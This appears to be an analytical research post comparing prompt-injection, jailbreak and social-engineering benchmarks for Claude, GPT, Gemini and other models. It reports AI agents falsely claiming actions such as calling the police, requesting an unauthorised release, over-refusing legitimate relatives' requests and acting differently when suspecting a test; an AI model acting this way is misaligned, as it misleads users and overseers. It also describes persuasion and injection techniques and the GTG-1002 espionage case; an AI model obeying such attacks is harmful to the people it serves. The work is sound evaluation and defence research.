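If the attack success rate falls from one model to the next, the new model may be harder to manipulate, or it may just have faced weaker attacks. Most of the published figures on prompt injection come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that come out with each release. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the company changed its benchmarks, attackers and safeguards as well as its models, so comparing figures from different cards can be misleading.

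### From 63% to 2%

Published figures suggest that attack success rates have fallen sharply. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, worked 4.7% of the time on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates as high as 92%. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 on a newer Gray Swan benchmark. A single attack worked 0.2% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time.

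The older benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART), uses attacks from a contest in which thousands of experts attack leading models. Gray Swan kept those that had worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 has one chart for planted instructions alone and a second, with higher success rates, that adds jailbreaks and users' attempts to override an application's instructions. The Decoder describes its figures as results for prompt injection. Writers use that term for both planted instructions and jailbreaks, so the 63% may include jailbreaks.

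That would help explain why later ART figures, which cover only planted instructions, are so much lower. In its May 2026 card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded within 100 attempts 6.0% of the time against Opus 4.7, 9.6% against Opus 4.8 and 15.9% against Sonnet 4.6. Some of the apparent progress since Opus 4.5 may therefore come from leaving jailbreaks out of the figures.

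Anthropic then stopped using ART because its models had scored near the maximum for several releases and the benchmark no longer distinguished between them. It switched to the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which it built with Gray Swan, other developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The benchmark's 28 scenarios involve irreversible harm, such as leaked private data, deleted files and unwanted payments. Contestants submitted attacks, and the testers selected 1,130 that worked well across different models.

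This benchmark tested Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 against the same attacks, so their results can be compared. The success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%, and the rate for single attempts fell from 0.5% to 0.2%. This improvement is much smaller than a fall from 63% to 2%. The attacks also date from the first quarter of 2026, before either model's release, so the contestants could not revise them against Opus 5.

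Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but that it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

### How 0% became 7%

In coding, however, reported attack success rates rose. A SuperAlign post about the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 gives a rate of 0%, even when attackers had 200 attempts. Three months later, Anthropic reported that 7.03% of single attempts worked against Opus 4.8 and that attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 57.5% of scenarios. Judged by these figures alone, Claude appears to have become much easier to manipulate.

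But the attacker had become stronger. Anthropic tests its coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from people. By May, the standard version could not find successful attacks against the latest Claude models, which fits the 0% for Opus 4.6. Gray Swan and Anthropic therefore trained a stronger attacker against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older models. Anthropic warned readers not to compare the new results with those in earlier cards.

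The scenarios may have changed much less. The new test used 40, and the percentages Anthropic published for Opus 4.5 in November, such as 10.0% and 17.5% within 200 attempts, are also consistent with 40 scenarios. A better attacker is therefore the most likely explanation for the jump from 0% to 7.03%. Anthropic didn't publish a result for Opus 4.6 against that attacker, so it's unclear from these figures whether Opus 4.8 was more or less resistant than Opus 4.6.

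Opus 4.8 was generally less resistant than Opus 4.7. The stronger attacker succeeded in 2.34% of single attempts against Opus 4.7, a third of its rate against Opus 4.8. In desktop tests, where the agent operates a computer through its screen, Anthropic used the same attacker for both models, and its success rate rose from 0.46% against Opus 4.7 to 7.14% against Opus 4.8. These results are with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

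Some of this decline may have come from reducing false alarms. Anthropic said that Opus 4.8 mistook harmless content for an injection less often and offered "a better trade-off between robustness and false positives". A company may reasonably make that choice, since customers won't use an agent that keeps stopping for no reason. Attack success rates can therefore rise from one release to the next even when a developer knows how to keep them lower.

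In July, Anthropic reported that the attack success rate on desktops had fallen from 7.14% for Opus 4.8 to 0.54% for Opus 5. The rate for Opus 4.7 had already been 0.46%, and attackers succeeded against each model in one of the 14 scenarios. Anthropic reported the same desktop figures for Opus 4.8 in May and July, so it had apparently not changed the test in between. The improvement on desktops therefore mostly made up for Opus 4.8 being easier to attack than Opus 4.7. In coding, Opus 5 did improve on Opus 4.7, with the rate falling from 2.34% to 0.56%.

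Even there, Opus 5 did not outperform every earlier model. The stronger attacker had failed in every attempt against Claude Mythos Preview when that model used extended thinking.

### What the safeguards add

Anthropic's browser tests measure the model's own resistance separately from the effect of the safeguards around it. In November 2025, Anthropic tested its Chrome extension against an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each web environment. For each model, the table shows what share of the attacks it encountered succeeded.

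| Model | Model alone | With old safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5 cut the attack success rate by about two-fifths. The improved safeguards cut it by more than four-fifths for either model, so Sonnet 4 with the new safeguards was considerably safer than Opus 4.5 without them. The original safeguards had reduced the rate very little, particularly for Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic, the improvements included a better classifier and better standing instructions for the model. The company still called a 1% success rate a meaningful risk.

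This kind of test also became too easy for newer models. Attacks in Anthropic's previous automated browser test succeeded against Opus 4.8 at a rate near zero, so the company asked professional attackers to find new attacks in more complex web environments. They worked against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic built 129 scenarios from the results. These attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 without safeguards. That is about four times the 8.0% for Opus 4.5 because the attacks had become much better, not because Claude had become easier to manipulate in a browser.

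Anthropic used the 129 scenarios again in July. The next table compares Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 on three surfaces, with extended thinking. Each percentage is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the number in brackets is how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt.

| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
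|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Desktop | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

In the browser, both the model and the safeguards made a large difference. Without safeguards, Opus 5 cut the share of successful attempts by almost 90% compared with Opus 4.8. But the strongest safeguards had already reduced Opus 4.8's rate to one success in 1,290 attempts, so switching to Opus 5 with those safeguards in place would have helped very little against these attacks.

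The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* rightly stresses that the 0% applies only with "auto mode" on. Auto mode combines probes, which check what the agent reads for planted instructions, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. Claude Cowork, the product Anthropic used for this test, runs the probes even when auto mode is off, so the risk for a customer who leaves it off is probably somewhere between the two browser figures for Opus 5.

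The same safeguards can help one model much more than another. In May, before Anthropic tested auto mode in this way, its browser safeguards cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.5% for Opus 4.8, but only from 50.7% to 23.6% for Sonnet 4.6. Safeguards also did less on desktops, where they lowered the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 but not the number of scenarios in which a persistent attacker eventually succeeded.

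Persistence also helps attackers in the coding scenarios. The share of successful attempts fell by 92% from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, but the number of scenarios that attackers broke within 200 attempts fell only from 23 to 13. An attacker who can try 200 times still succeeds in about a third of the scenarios, unless the probes are on.

No model in the July tests had the lowest attack success rate in every setting. Without safeguards, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 0.93% of attempts in the browser, a lower rate than for Opus 5, but in 2.25% on desktops, a higher rate. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in only 0.45% of attempts in coding but in 29.7% in the browser. Attacks on the earlier Mythos Preview had succeeded in only 5.9% of attempts on the browser scenarios, so the newer model was several times easier to manipulate there.

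Extended thinking also cut the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 in coding from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%. A single figure for Claude's resistance to injection would hide differences like these.

### Other developers

It is harder to tell whether other companies' models have improved, because the companies publish less. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 models and Meta's Llama models. Anthropic reported injection results on four surfaces and showed how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, for already known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google published no injection results, and Meta used the AgentDojo benchmark.

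The IPI benchmark compares models from different companies, though the results come from Anthropic's card. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from outside Anthropic. The rate was 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. It was higher for the other versions of GPT-5.6, at 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A single attack on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is higher than the success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts.

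The results for OpenAI's models weaken the optimists' case. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, its automated attacker, yet GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly better than GPT-5.5. The training may have helped more against other kinds of attack, and GPT-5.5 may already have had some similar training. But the training did not produce the large gain against outsiders' attacks that readers might expect from OpenAI's own tests.

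The set-up of Anthropic's comparison probably doesn't favor Claude. Anthropic tested Claude without extra safeguards but tested the other models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. It also excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison because contestants had targeted that model when producing the attacks. Still, Anthropic chose which benchmark to publish, and its models came first.

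Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a page from a site that collects benchmark results, lists attack success rates from May 2026 on another injection test. Opus 4.6 had the lowest, at 10.7%, followed by the open model Kimi K2.5 at 16.6%. GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were all between 27% and 30%. The ranking gives some support to Anthropic's claim to lead the field, but the 0% rate Opus 4.6 had in coding did not carry over to this test.

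GPT-5.5 is an even clearer example of why relying on one test is risky. No attack on it succeeded in Peters-Gill and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, but on the IPI benchmark attackers succeeded within 15 attempts about a fifth of the time. A developer who published only the AgentDojo result could claim to have solved prompt injection.

OpenAI says in its safety overview that the newer GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection better than Sol, but gives no attack success rates. The overview is therefore weaker evidence than Anthropic's tables, even though both companies were assessing their own products.

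### Jailbreaks

The overview makes a similar claim about jailbreaks. OpenAI bases it on offline tests, attacks by people inside and outside the company, and new rounds of automated attacks. OpenAI also checks that Astra resists jailbreaks that testers found earlier. This check is useful because retraining can make a model vulnerable to old jailbreaks again. But passing it shows only that the old jailbreaks no longer work, and attackers can invent new ones.

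Astra's resistance also depends on who is using it. OpenAI trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. An attacker OpenAI has not flagged may therefore find the model easier to jailbreak than one it has. A single jailbreak rate would combine results for both groups.

Jailbreaks can succeed much more often in long conversations. VentureBeat reports that in an independent test of GPT-5.2, Promptfoo found that their success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when attackers could use several turns. This is one test of a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times, so it is weak evidence about Astra. But because extra turns made such a difference, OpenAI's claim about Astra's resistance in long conversations would be important if outside tests confirmed it.

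Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are better evidence of progress, because testers found no universal jailbreak for the final version, though that result covers only help with weapons such as chemical and biological ones. Anthropic said in September that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity cybersecurity jailbreak for Opus 5.5. But it had also set the classifiers to block more than it would like, as a temporary margin of safety while it worked on false positives, so some of the resistance came from settings that also blocked legitimate requests.

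Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that by November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was blocking about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, better classifiers have reduced over-refusal without making jailbreaks easier, which is progress even though attack success rates have not fallen.

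Anthropic also measures how often its models refuse openly malicious requests, such as a request to write malware. These requests are undisguised, so the test doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks, but an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak if the model complies with a plain request. In Anthropic's November 2025 test of the coding agent Claude Code, Opus 4.1 refused 48.16% of such requests and Opus 4.5 refused 77.80%. With the extra instructions that Anthropic uses in the product, the rates were 84.29% and 97.35%.

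Later results are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in May that Opus 4.8 refused 95.08% of malicious coding requests. In July, after updating the test, it reported 89.42% for the same model and 89.00% for Opus 5. Comparing Opus 4.8's May score with Opus 5's July score would show a drop of six points, almost all of it due to the update. On malicious desktop tasks, which had not changed, the refusal rate fell from 89.29% for Opus 4.7 to 81.70% for Opus 4.8, then rose to 93.75% for Opus 5.

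The rise did not last. In Anthropic's coding and desktop tests without extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models compared. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on the injection tests that Anthropic reported but was worse at refusing malicious requests from its own user, so scores for injection and misuse can move in opposite directions.

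### Reasons to doubt the figures

Anthropic has a commercial reason to report low attack success rates, because businesses are more likely to give Claude access to their mailboxes and files if they think it resists injection. It also chooses which of its test results to publish. But it has published a good deal of unfavorable evidence, including the poor results for Opus 4.8. When it replaced tests its models passed almost perfectly with harder ones, the measured attack success rate in the browser rose from near zero to 31.5%.

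A subtler problem is which older models a comparison includes. Anthropic's July tables for coding, desktops and browsers leave out Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 is the only earlier Opus model in them, so Opus 5 seems to be more than ten times safer on desktops than its predecessor. Including Opus 4.7 would have made the same result look like a return to an earlier level of safety. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, since its May card is public, but few customers will compare it with the July tables.

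A more serious objection is that many of the attacks were fixed or out of date. Anthropic warns that a model may do well against known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. The IPI attacks were months old when they were tested on Opus 5. Professional attackers had developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, and the automated coding attacker had been trained on earlier models. Opus 5 may have done better partly because attackers had not yet had time to learn its particular weaknesses. Opus 4.6, for example, had a 0% attack success rate in coding until someone trained a better attacker.

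The tests may also exaggerate the danger. Shade's stronger version trained on the same 40 coding scenarios that Anthropic used to score it, and it could make 200 attempts at each. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts raise the chance of someone noticing. The figures may therefore overstate the risk from an ordinary criminal, though they may understate the risk from a determined one who can practise on Opus 5 itself.

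Live attacks by people avoid some of these problems. In May, Anthropic reported results from a one-week contest it ran with Gray Swan, in which experts tried to inject instructions into several companies' models without knowing which model they were attacking. The 12 scenarios were divided equally among coding, browsing and other tool use. Opus 4.8 finished between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, as it had on ART, and ahead of comparable models from other companies. This makes it less likely that Anthropic's lead comes from its choice of automated tests. Anthropic was still preparing a contest for Opus 5 when the model came out, so the low rates in the July card had not been checked in this way.

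Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. This probably doesn't explain Opus 5's gains, since it voiced such suspicions less often than Opus 4.8, though a model can suspect a test without saying so. According to Help Net Security, the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A low attack success rate for either would therefore be less reassuring than the same rate for Opus 5.

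## Whether resisting planted instructions also means resisting persuasion

A model that ignores planted commands may still believe a stranger who claims to be the user's mother and asks for money to pay a hospital bill. If learning to ignore planted commands also helps models resist ordinary lies, optimists can treat the falling attack success rates as a sign of general improvement. If it doesn't, developers will have to separately train models to resist fraud.

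### Detecting commands and judging claims

If an agent reads a web page that contains an order to forward a file, it can refuse without knowing anything about the recipient. It only has to notice that the order came from the page and not from its user. But if the agent reads in an email that a supplier has changed its bank account, it has to decide whether this is true, and an honest supplier might have written exactly the same email.

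Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that attackers can manipulate agents with false or biased information alone, and that defences built to find hidden commands don't stop this. For example, DataSentinel, a detector discussed in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), gives a model an instruction along with the suspect text and raises an alarm if the text diverts the model from that instruction. A document that merely contains a false statement doesn't divert the model, so it doesn't trigger the alarm.

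*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports a test of two detectors on pairs of emails that differed only in one clause, which in one version claimed an authorisation the user had not given. Each detector's score is how often it rated an email with such a claim as more suspicious than one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59. No detector could have done this reliably, because the emails didn't reveal what the user had authorised. Any filter that reads incoming mail without knowing the user's wishes has the same problem.

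Training a detector to find instructions can make it worse at noticing false statements. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a small model tuned to spot instructions that conflict with a user's question. Before the tuning, it flagged 14.3% of passages that only stated false facts, such as the wrong number of episodes in a television series. Afterwards it flagged 0.7%. The model had apparently been flagging odd text in general, and the tuning narrowed it to instructions. This was a small detector rather than an agent, though, and it caught few of the false passages even before the tuning.

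False claims don't always persuade models. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites a 2026 experiment by Thornton in which comments claiming that someone had already audited the code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. Those models could examine the code themselves. Schlichtkrull wants other agents to check claims too, by looking for outside evidence and assessing their sources, as automated fact-checkers do. This should help more with public facts than with private ones, such as whether someone's father is in hospital.

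### An impostor who knows the family

The most detailed test of agents against ordinary fraud is *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark that gave agents control of simulated apps for payments, messages, shopping and other parts of a user's life. An attacker, played by GPT-5.4, posed as someone such as a relative and tried to get money or sensitive information. The attacker could only send messages, and could not change the agent's instructions or the output of its tools.

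The benchmark has 320 tasks, with five scenarios at each of four difficulty levels in each of eight domains, in both Chinese and English. In one domain, the agent manages its own spending allowance. The researchers based the tasks on real frauds and consulted anti-fraud specialists. A typical attacker builds trust, asks for a small sum and then asks for larger ones. The attacker changes approach when the agent refuses, and gives up after five refusals in a row.

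At the first level, the attacker knows almost nothing about the user, and at the second he knows basic facts about the family. The agent can check his story at both levels, for example by calling the real mother, who will say she is fine. At the third level, he knows private details such as medical results and recent payments, and the agent can't reach anyone who could contradict him. At the fourth, accomplices answer the agent's calls and confirm the lie.

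The table shows how often attackers got money or sensitive information from each model, first by deception alone and then by deception combined with planted commands.

| Model | Chinese | Chinese, with commands | English | English, with commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 72.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
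| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2% | 66.2% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 27.5% |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 58.1% | 70.6% | 39.4% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 53.7% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.6% | 76.9% | 75.0% | 78.8% |
| Seed 2.0 | 79.4% | 85.6% | 94.4% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

Every model fell for some of the lies. GPT-6 beat GPT-5.4 in Chinese by about two tasks out of 160, a difference that could be due to chance. Opus 4.6 had resisted every planted command in Anthropic's coding tests of early 2026, but it failed in more than a third of the tasks against a patient liar who used no planted commands.

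Agents seldom checked the attacker's story, even though the standard prompt told every agent that it must verify suspicious requests through independent channels. In the Chinese tasks, they made 14.5% of the possible checks on average. Checking more often didn't guarantee safety. DeepSeek v4 made the most checks, 31.6%, and still failed in three-quarters of the Chinese tasks. In one English conversation at the fourth level, it contacted all five available sources, got false confirmation from the accomplices and sent $6,550 in six payments.

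Attacks succeeded far more often from the third level on. He and colleagues call verification the main defence and attribute the rise to its loss. But the attacker at that level also knows much more about the user and makes a longer series of requests, either of which could explain part of the rise. Since agents made so few checks even when they could, losing the chance to check may matter less than the researchers think.

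They also conclude that resistance to social engineering depends on language, because GPT-5.4 did much worse in English and MiniMax 2.7 did much better. But the researchers designed the Chinese and English tasks separately, with different apps, characters and social norms, so the models may have been responding to the stories rather than the language.

SEA has no human baseline, so it can't show whether these agents are more gullible than people. People do fall for lies of this kind. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, according to Federal Trade Commission figures cited by He and colleagues. A person might notice that a message didn't sound like his mother, or might panic and pay at once. The attackers were also simulated, all using the same model. A human swindler, or one using a cloned voice, might do better or worse.

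### When the liar also plants commands

In half of the experiment, the attacker's messages included text telling the agent to ignore its safety rules and act immediately. This raised the attacker's success rate against GPT-5.4 in Chinese from 18.1% to 68.8%, but lowered it against Opus 4.6 from 35.0% to 15.6%.

He and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6 recognised the planted commands and became more suspicious of the whole conversation. If so, it had something like the interruption reflex that Schneier and Raghavan say models lack, but the reflex needed planted commands to trigger it. Gemini 3.1 and GLM-5 also did better when the attacker added commands, in both languages. A sensible attacker would leave the commands out against these models and only lie, because resistance to injection does not protect them from lies.

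GPT-5.4's result is harder to explain, since OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source. The attacker's messages may have appeared where a user's normally would, so that the model gave them the same priority as a user's.

An attacker who can choose between the two methods will use whichever works better. In Chinese, such an attacker succeeds 35.0% of the time against Opus 4.6, 42.5% against GPT-6 and 68.8% against GPT-5.4. By this measure, Opus 4.6 is the most resistant of the eleven models, although it came third when attackers could only lie.

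He and colleagues conclude that defences against social engineering and technical attacks are "two orthogonal capability dimensions", meaning that a model's strength in one is unrelated to its strength in the other. Their figures don't support so strong a claim. The same four models did worst in Chinese with and without planted commands. Ranking all eleven models under each condition gives a correlation of about 0.83, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Some of that similarity is inevitable, because both conditions contain the same lies. Measuring how closely the two kinds of resistance are related would require a third condition with planted commands and no lies.

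Planted commands lowered the average loss per task in Chinese for nine of the eleven models, even though attacks on most of the nine succeeded more often. For Qwen3-8B, the average fell from ¥3,536 to ¥891. The researchers think the commands disrupted the gradual escalation from small sums to large ones, because the agent either paid a little straight away or refused. The other two models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6, lost money more often and lost more of it.

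### Caution that blocks honest requests

He and colleagues added five safety rules to the agent's instructions, including one to verify a person's identity before transferring money. The rules protected GPT-5.4 much better against lies alone than against lies combined with planted commands to ignore its instructions. In Chinese, with the rules in place, lies alone succeeded in 0.6% of tasks (one in 160), compared with 45.0% when the attacker also planted commands. In English, the rules cut the success rate of lies alone from 43.1% to 16.3%, but the rate with planted commands fell only from 72.5% to 70.6%.

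GPT-5.4 also refused many honest people. The researchers gave agents legitimate requests from real contacts, with everyone available to confirm them. In Chinese, GPT-5.4 refused 45.0% of these without the safety rules and 55.0% with them. There were only 40 requests in each language, so the increase was only four requests and could be due to chance. The 45.0% matters more, because an agent that refuses nearly half of its user's real relatives isn't reliably telling liars from honest people, and some of its low attack success rate must come from refusing in general. He and colleagues didn't report results on legitimate requests for GPT-6, so general refusal may also explain some of its 16.9% attack success rate.

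Refusing more requests didn't protect Opus 4.6 much. It refused 37.5% of legitimate requests in Chinese and 7.5% in English, but attackers succeeded at similar rates in both languages. Seed 2.0 carried out every legitimate request without checking any, and also fell for most of the fraudulent ones.

The same safety rules had a better effect on GLM-5 because they led it to verify requests, whereas they mostly made the other model more reluctant. GLM-5's attack success rate in Chinese fell from 61.8% to 36.9%. It refused 10.0% of legitimate requests, up from none, but verified and completed 82.5% of them, up from 10.0%.

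GLM-5 also claimed more often to have done things it hadn't, with such claims rising from 187 to 221 across the Chinese tasks. For example, agents in the benchmark sometimes told the attacker that they had called the police without using any tool to do so. A user who reads the conversation later may wrongly think that someone has reported the fraud, although bluffing to a swindler may otherwise be harmless, and people do it too.

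### Training against liars

Developers can also train models against this kind of fraud. In a method called META-SEA, GPT-5.4 invents frauds, tries them on a small model and revises them based on the results. It keeps notes on what worked, but its weights don't change. The defender, Qwen3-8B, learns by reinforcement. At each turn, it earns a reward for checking a claim or resisting pressure, and a penalty for a dangerous action such as sending money or opening stored passwords. At the end of the conversation, it gains 1 point if the attack failed and loses half a point if it succeeded. The training also includes legitimate requests, to discourage the model from refusing them.

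On the Chinese benchmark tasks, which were not used in training, the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B fell from 84.3% to 38.8% after training. In English, it fell from 90.0% to 41.3%. The trained model still completed 87.5% of legitimate Chinese requests and refused 5.0%. It became better at telling honest people from liars, which brings a small open model close to Opus 4.6 on this benchmark. When attackers also planted commands, their success rate in Chinese fell from 86.2% to 51.3%, though the model may only have become better at resisting the lies in those attacks, not the commands.

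Smaller experiments with 40 of the Chinese tasks help show which parts of the training mattered. Attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time after five rounds of training, but 62.5% of the time when neither the frauds nor the attacker's notes improved between rounds. When the model received a reward only at the end of each conversation, attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time and the model checked claims much less often, which suggests that it had learned to refuse without learning to investigate.

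More training didn't help beyond a point. Between the fifth and seventh rounds, the attack success rate rose from 40.0% to 45.0%, and the model went from making 25.2% of the possible checks to making 20.4%. The rise in successful attacks was only two tasks out of 40, which is weak evidence that the training had started to do harm, but it does show that a developer can't assume each new round will make the model safer.

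This kind of training needs convincing frauds, and models are not yet very good at inventing them unaided. When three models designed tasks given only a domain and a difficulty level, the best set succeeded 31.3% of the time against the untrained Qwen3-8B, compared with 84.3% for tasks designed by people. The models' frauds asked for unrealistic sums too early and referred to facts that weren't in the user's records. Giving the attacker feedback from earlier conversations evidently helps, since META-SEA's training carried over to the human-designed tasks. But each of those tasks took about an hour to design, so people can't easily produce as many as training requires.

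### Classic persuasion

People can also talk a model into breaking its developer's rules without posing as anyone its user knows. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles from research on how people influence one another. Their co-author Robert Cialdini is the psychologist whose work made the principles famous.

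The team asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making six regulated substances. For each principle, they compared a request that used it with a control request that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and version, or 126,000 in all. Another model judged whether each reply complied fully, partly or not at all, and its judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

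The models complied in 35.3% of the control conversations and 51.3% of those that used persuasion. The control rate doesn't show how often models usually help with such requests, because the researchers chose substances for which models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. The 16-percentage-point increase is the important result. Persuasion raised compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

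| Principle | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |

Commitment, which means getting agreement to a smaller request first, had the largest effect in the study by Meincke and colleagues. But in their published example, the control conversation had no earlier request. The model may therefore have complied partly because the conversation already contained similar chemistry, and not only because it acted as though bound by its earlier answer. The researchers warn against ranking the persuasion principles because the effects depend heavily on wording.

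In an earlier experiment with GPT-4o mini, persuasion raised compliance much more, from 33.4% to 72.1%. That doesn't prove that newer models are much harder to persuade, because the earlier test included easier requests, such as asking the model to insult the user. Newer models' reactions to tactics they notice are better evidence of change. One model wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up". In *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), Meincke and Shapiro say that compliance falls sharply when models detect persuasion, so they had to make some of their appeals less obvious. Opus 4.6 likewise became harder to fool when its attackers gave themselves away.

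Meincke and colleagues think models learn these responses from human writing, in which people defer to experts and keep their promises, and from training that rewards agreeable answers. Meincke and Shapiro mentioned to Dolan that models were more likely to comply when told that a survey of people favoured complying, but that a survey of AIs had no effect. Their explanation would account for this odd difference.

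If that explanation is right, training a model to ignore commands in web pages may leave its response to persuasion mostly unchanged. Researchers could test this directly by running the same conversations on GPT-5 Mini before and after the hierarchy training that Guo and colleagues gave it. Meincke and colleagues tested only small, cheap models, so it's unclear how far their results apply to the most capable ones. They also had no human participants, so a person who knew how to make a controlled drug might give in to the same tactics either more or less often than these models did.

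### Agents that deceive agents

An agent may also have to deal with other companies' agents, which can lie too. Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, simulated an organisation that asks its agent to prepare a briefing but has not approved its release. Another agent, supposedly there to help, asks for the briefing to go out anyway.

In one comparison, the deceptive agent sometimes added that the recipient had already agreed to help with the work. In fact, it had agreed only to prepare the briefing and have it checked. Without this appeal, the recipient asked to release the briefing without permission in 26 of 60 cases (43.3%), compared with 58 of 60 (96.7%) with it. All its final reports were still accurate, and it hadn't believed anything false about the event they described. It had treated its agreement to prepare the briefing as permission to release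 it.

However, the recipient made unauthorised requests in all 60 cases where there had been no earlier agreement. The agreement may have restrained the recipient at first, perhaps by reminding it of its limits, until the appeal cancelled most of that effect. Boots cautions that the conversations also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

Claiming authority made no measurable difference, but the test could hardly have detected one. With or without the claim, the recipient never marked an unsupported fact as verified, and it always asked for an action without approval in the cases that tested this.

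Boots also tested two defences on a separate set of 80 attacks. Showing the recipient where each report came from raised unauthorised requests from 47.5% to 76.25%. Giving it checked evidence and telling it to compare each action with its permissions reduced them to 15.0%. The recipient still completed all 80 legitimate tasks under either defence. A program outside the model blocked every unauthorised request that remained.

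These results are a reason not to rely too heavily on labels. The recipient could see the deceptive agent's genuine identity, but knowing who is speaking doesn't establish whether the speaker can approve a release. However, Boots used one small model, Qwen3-4B, for both sides of the conversation, and only two fictional tasks. A more capable agent might not make such a basic mistake about its permissions.

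### The spies who posed as security testers

In the best-documented real-world case, a model's own users told it a false story. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the coding agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

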